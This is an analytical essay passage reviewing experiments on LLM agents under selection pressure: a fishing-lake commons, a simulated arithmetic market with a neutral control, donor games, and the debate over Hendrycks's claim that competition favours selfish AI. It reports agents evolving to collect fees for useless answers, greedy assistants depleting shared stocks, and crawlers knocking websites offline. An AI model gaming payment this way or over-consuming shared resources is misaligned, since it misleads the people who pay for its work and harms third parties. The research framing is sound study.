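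*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses a fish stock that can collapse. Ten villagers fish in a lake that holds up to 300 fish, and each villager's catch is proportional to its effort and to the number of fish present. The fish regrow logistically, with r = 0.2 in a "harsh" setting and r = 0.6 in a "rich" one. The maximum sustainable yield is therefore 15 fish a round in the harsh setting and 45 in the rich one, or 1.5 and 4.5 per villager. Villagers must eat every round, can punish one another, and vote on a common norm.

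The researchers first tested simple agents that followed numerical rules and copied the strategies and beliefs of peers with higher payoffs. The copying formula had the same form as the one for the assistants. They ran each condition 100 times. Groups that started altruistic lasted longest in the harsh lake. In the rich lake, mixed groups did best, and selfish groups outlasted altruistic ones because altruists sometimes caught too little to survive.

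This last result depends on how the study measures survival. A run ends when the stock collapses or the first villager starves, so a selfish group that is depleting its lake could outscore an altruistic group whose lake is healthy. The result shows that too much restraint can be dangerous in a rich lake, but not that selfish groups conserve fish better.

The language-model villagers do not copy each other's strategies. Each one reads about its peers' effort and payoffs and then decides whether to change its own rule, which starts as a sentence such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Compete to harvest more than others". This part of the study therefore tests social learning by reasoning, not selection by copying. Gupta and colleagues compared seven models, with ten runs of up to 50 rounds per condition:

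| Lake | Models | Survival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harsh | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o | longer if villagers start out altruistic |
| Harsh | smaller models | early collapse, whatever the starting attitude |
| Rich | DeepSeek-R1 | often the full 50 rounds, especially from a selfish start |
| Rich | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o | about 30 rounds, largely independent of the starting attitude |
| Rich | smaller models | often longer if villagers start out selfish |

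DeepSeek-R1 lasted significantly longer than every other model in the rich lake. In the harsh lake the differences were weaker, and only one pair, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, differed significantly. The norms the villagers proposed may help explain why DeepSeek-R1 did well. In one example from the rich lake, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o villagers both began by recommending full effort. The DeepSeek-R1 villagers had cut this to 0.6 by round 10, but the GPT-4o villagers took until round 30.

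The researchers then removed either the information about successful peers or the vote on a norm, or both, for three of the models. Averaged over both lakes and all starting attitudes, survival was as follows:

| What the villagers had | Average survival in rounds |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Information about peers only | 17.6 |
| Vote on a norm only | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23 |

The last figure is calculated from the other three and the overall average of 21.0. Information about peers had little effect by itself, and groups that could vote did no better with it, and perhaps did worse. Groups that started selfish and had only the vote lasted 38.2 rounds. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents may imitate short-term winners. Before the lake runs low, the villager with the highest payoff is often the one that fishes most, so learning from success can spread greed even when no program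 copies a strategy.

### When rewriting looks like selection

Selection is only one possible cause of change in a population over generations. Copying a language model's instructions often means asking a model to rewrite them, and that model might tend to make any prompt longer, more careful or more polite. Such a mutation bias can push the whole population in one direction even if no variant has an advantage. In a small population, a variant can also become common by chance alone, which is called drift.

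Suppose that a rewrite adds the instruction "work carefully" to 20% of the prompts that lack it and drops it from 5% of those that have it. If no prompt has the instruction at first and parents are chosen at random, the expected share that has it after t rewrites is

0.8 · (1 − 0.75^t)

This gives 46% after three rewrites and 75% after ten. Someone who compared only the first and last generations might conclude that careful prompts had outcompeted careless ones.

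*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* included a control for this problem. Its 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different system prompts, answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. They paid a fine for wrong answers in one market and a fee for every token they wrote in another. New agents replaced bankrupt ones, using rewritten copies of the prompts of the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no information about the payments or bankruptcy, so they could not plan around them.

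In a third, neutral condition, nobody earned or paid anything. The researchers removed two random agents each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts. The prompts still varied and were still inherited, but success no longer affected which ones were copied. Each condition had ten runs:

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
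| --- | --- | --- |
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Payment for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points in the first market, but selection may not explain all of that increase, because accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, which had no selection. The 29-point rise was not statistically significant, but it was large enough that the researchers could not rule out a mutation bias. It may overstate the bias in the first market, where fewer than one agent was replaced per round on average, compared with two in the neutral condition.

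Three of the four changes differed enough from the neutral runs that selection could explain them. These were the rise in accuracy under fines and the falls in accuracy and token use when tokens cost money. The rise in token use under fines was too close to the neutral result to attribute to selection. Family trees of the prompts also support selection as the explanation for the changes in the token market. In eight of its ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single original prompt, which did not happen in any neutral run.

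Accuracy fell in the token market, even though wrong answers were not rewarded, because selection favoured short answers and agents that write less also tend to calculate less carefully. Surviving prompts contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". A trait can therefore spread or disappear because it is linked to another one that selection favours. Agents' tendency to consume a shared resource could change in the same way, but this market provides no evidence of that because its agents do not draw on one.

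Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied generosity but did not include a neutral control. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and take turns as donor and recipient, never meeting the same partner twice. The recipient gets twice what the donor gives up, and the donor can see how the recipient has behaved towards others. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continues for ten generations.

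Groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Claude's strategies included increasingly elaborate ways of punishing agents that gave too little, while GPT-4o's became more distrustful over time. Only the Claude groups earned more when agents could also pay to punish others. Results varied between runs of the same model.

Survival in this game depends on being richer than the other agents, so generosity puts an agent at an immediate disadvantage. A donor that gives 5 of its 10 units is left with 5, while its partner ends up with 20. Selection can favour generous agents only if others later reward them or withhold donations from stingy ones. The increasingly elaborate punishments in the Claude groups make this explanation plausible.

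However, Claude might tend to write more generous or more elaborate strategies each time it reads a set of existing ones, and GPT-4o might tend to write more cautious ones. The agents can also take into account that only the best-performing half will survive. According to the simulated-market study, Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their design cannot rule out mutation bias. A suitable control would choose the six survivors at random and leave everything else unchanged. If Claude's donations still rose, selection could not be the reason.

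In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 100 generations. Their prompts, written in English, French or Hindi, replicate and mutate. Cooperation persisted in all three languages and in every network of contacts, though its stability depended on the network. By the same test, this persistence would be evidence of selection only if randomly copied prompts became less cooperative.

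The study of 512 assistants avoids the problem because users copy a label exactly and no model rewrites it. Its two attitudes mutate into each other equally often, so each should average 50% without selection. In the shared-stock game, the Collective share was 19% in groups of 64, far enough below 50% to be good evidence of selection against it. In groups of four it was 56%, only slightly above 50%. Selection in those smaller groups clearly affected the choice of model, since Gemini's share reached 84% and would average 33% without selection.

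### The argument that competition favours selfish AI

In 2023, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will tend to favour selfish AI systems. AI systems vary, later versions inherit much from earlier ones, and developers and users keep the versions that succeed. If systems that put their own spread ahead of human interests do better, they will become more common whether or not anyone wants them to. The argument resembles Hardin's claim that conscience eliminates itself, though here companies and users decide which variants leave successors.

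The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argued in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that the selection of AI systems is more like the breeding of domestic animals than like evolution in the wild, because people choose which systems to develop further and can choose obedient ones. Boudry repeated the point in *Domesticated, Not Feral* (2026), a response to a warning about evolvable AI by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry. The three answered that the threat was too grave to leave to intuition. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao accept that evolving AI could be dangerous, but argue that selfishness is not the reason.

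The experiments test what happens if people copy whichever agents earn most, which is one part of this dispute. Selfish assistants took over in groups of 64, but a restrained model did well in groups of 4, and mechanisms such as contracts made selection favour cooperation. Competition therefore favours selfish behaviour when an agent keeps most of what it gains from greed and bears little of the damage, but not in general.

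The shared-stock results also show a limit to the comparison with breeding. Users fully control which assistant they adopt, and each chooses the type that earns more for its owner. The assistants are fully domesticated in this sense, yet they empty the stock. Breeding can remove traits that harm the breeder, but a greedy assistant in a large group mainly harms people other than its owner.

The simulated token market shows how selection can produce agents that resemble Hendrycks's selfish systems without having any selfish intention. Agents kept their costs down and still collected their fee for useless answers. A customer who checked the answers would have stopped paying, so the result applies most directly where checking is difficult or nobody does it.

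None of these studies can show that such selection is already shaping deployed AI systems. The researchers wrote the copying rules themselves, and real users may also stay with a familiar brand, avoid the trouble or expense of switching, or care about more than earnings. The agents in these experiments also do not reproduce without human help. If they did, the comparison with domestic animals would no longer hold.

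### Crawlers that overload websites

Competition for a shared resource already causes damage outside simulations. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* mentions crawlers, programs that download web pages to collect training data for language models. Crawlers competing for data from small code-hosting websites sent so many requests that some of the sites went down, as if under deliberate attack. The paper cites a March 2025 notice from one host, SourceHut, titled "LLM Crawlers Continue to DDoS SourceHut". DDoS, short for distributed denial of service, means flooding a site with requests from many computers.

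A website's capacity has the main features of a common-pool resource. Anyone can send requests, and the server cannot use the same processing time to answer someone else. Each operator keeps the data its crawler collects, but the slowdown affects all visitors. Unlike a fish stock, the capacity returns as soon as traffic falls, so overloading a server usually causes congestion rather than lasting depletion. The loss would last longer if the owner closed the site or put its pages behind a login.

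The outages are evidence of overuse, but not of selection. Selection would require operators to copy or expand aggressive crawlers more often than considerate ones because the aggressive ones bring in more data. The study presents no evidence of this. The same outages would occur if a few operators independently decided to download as fast as possible.
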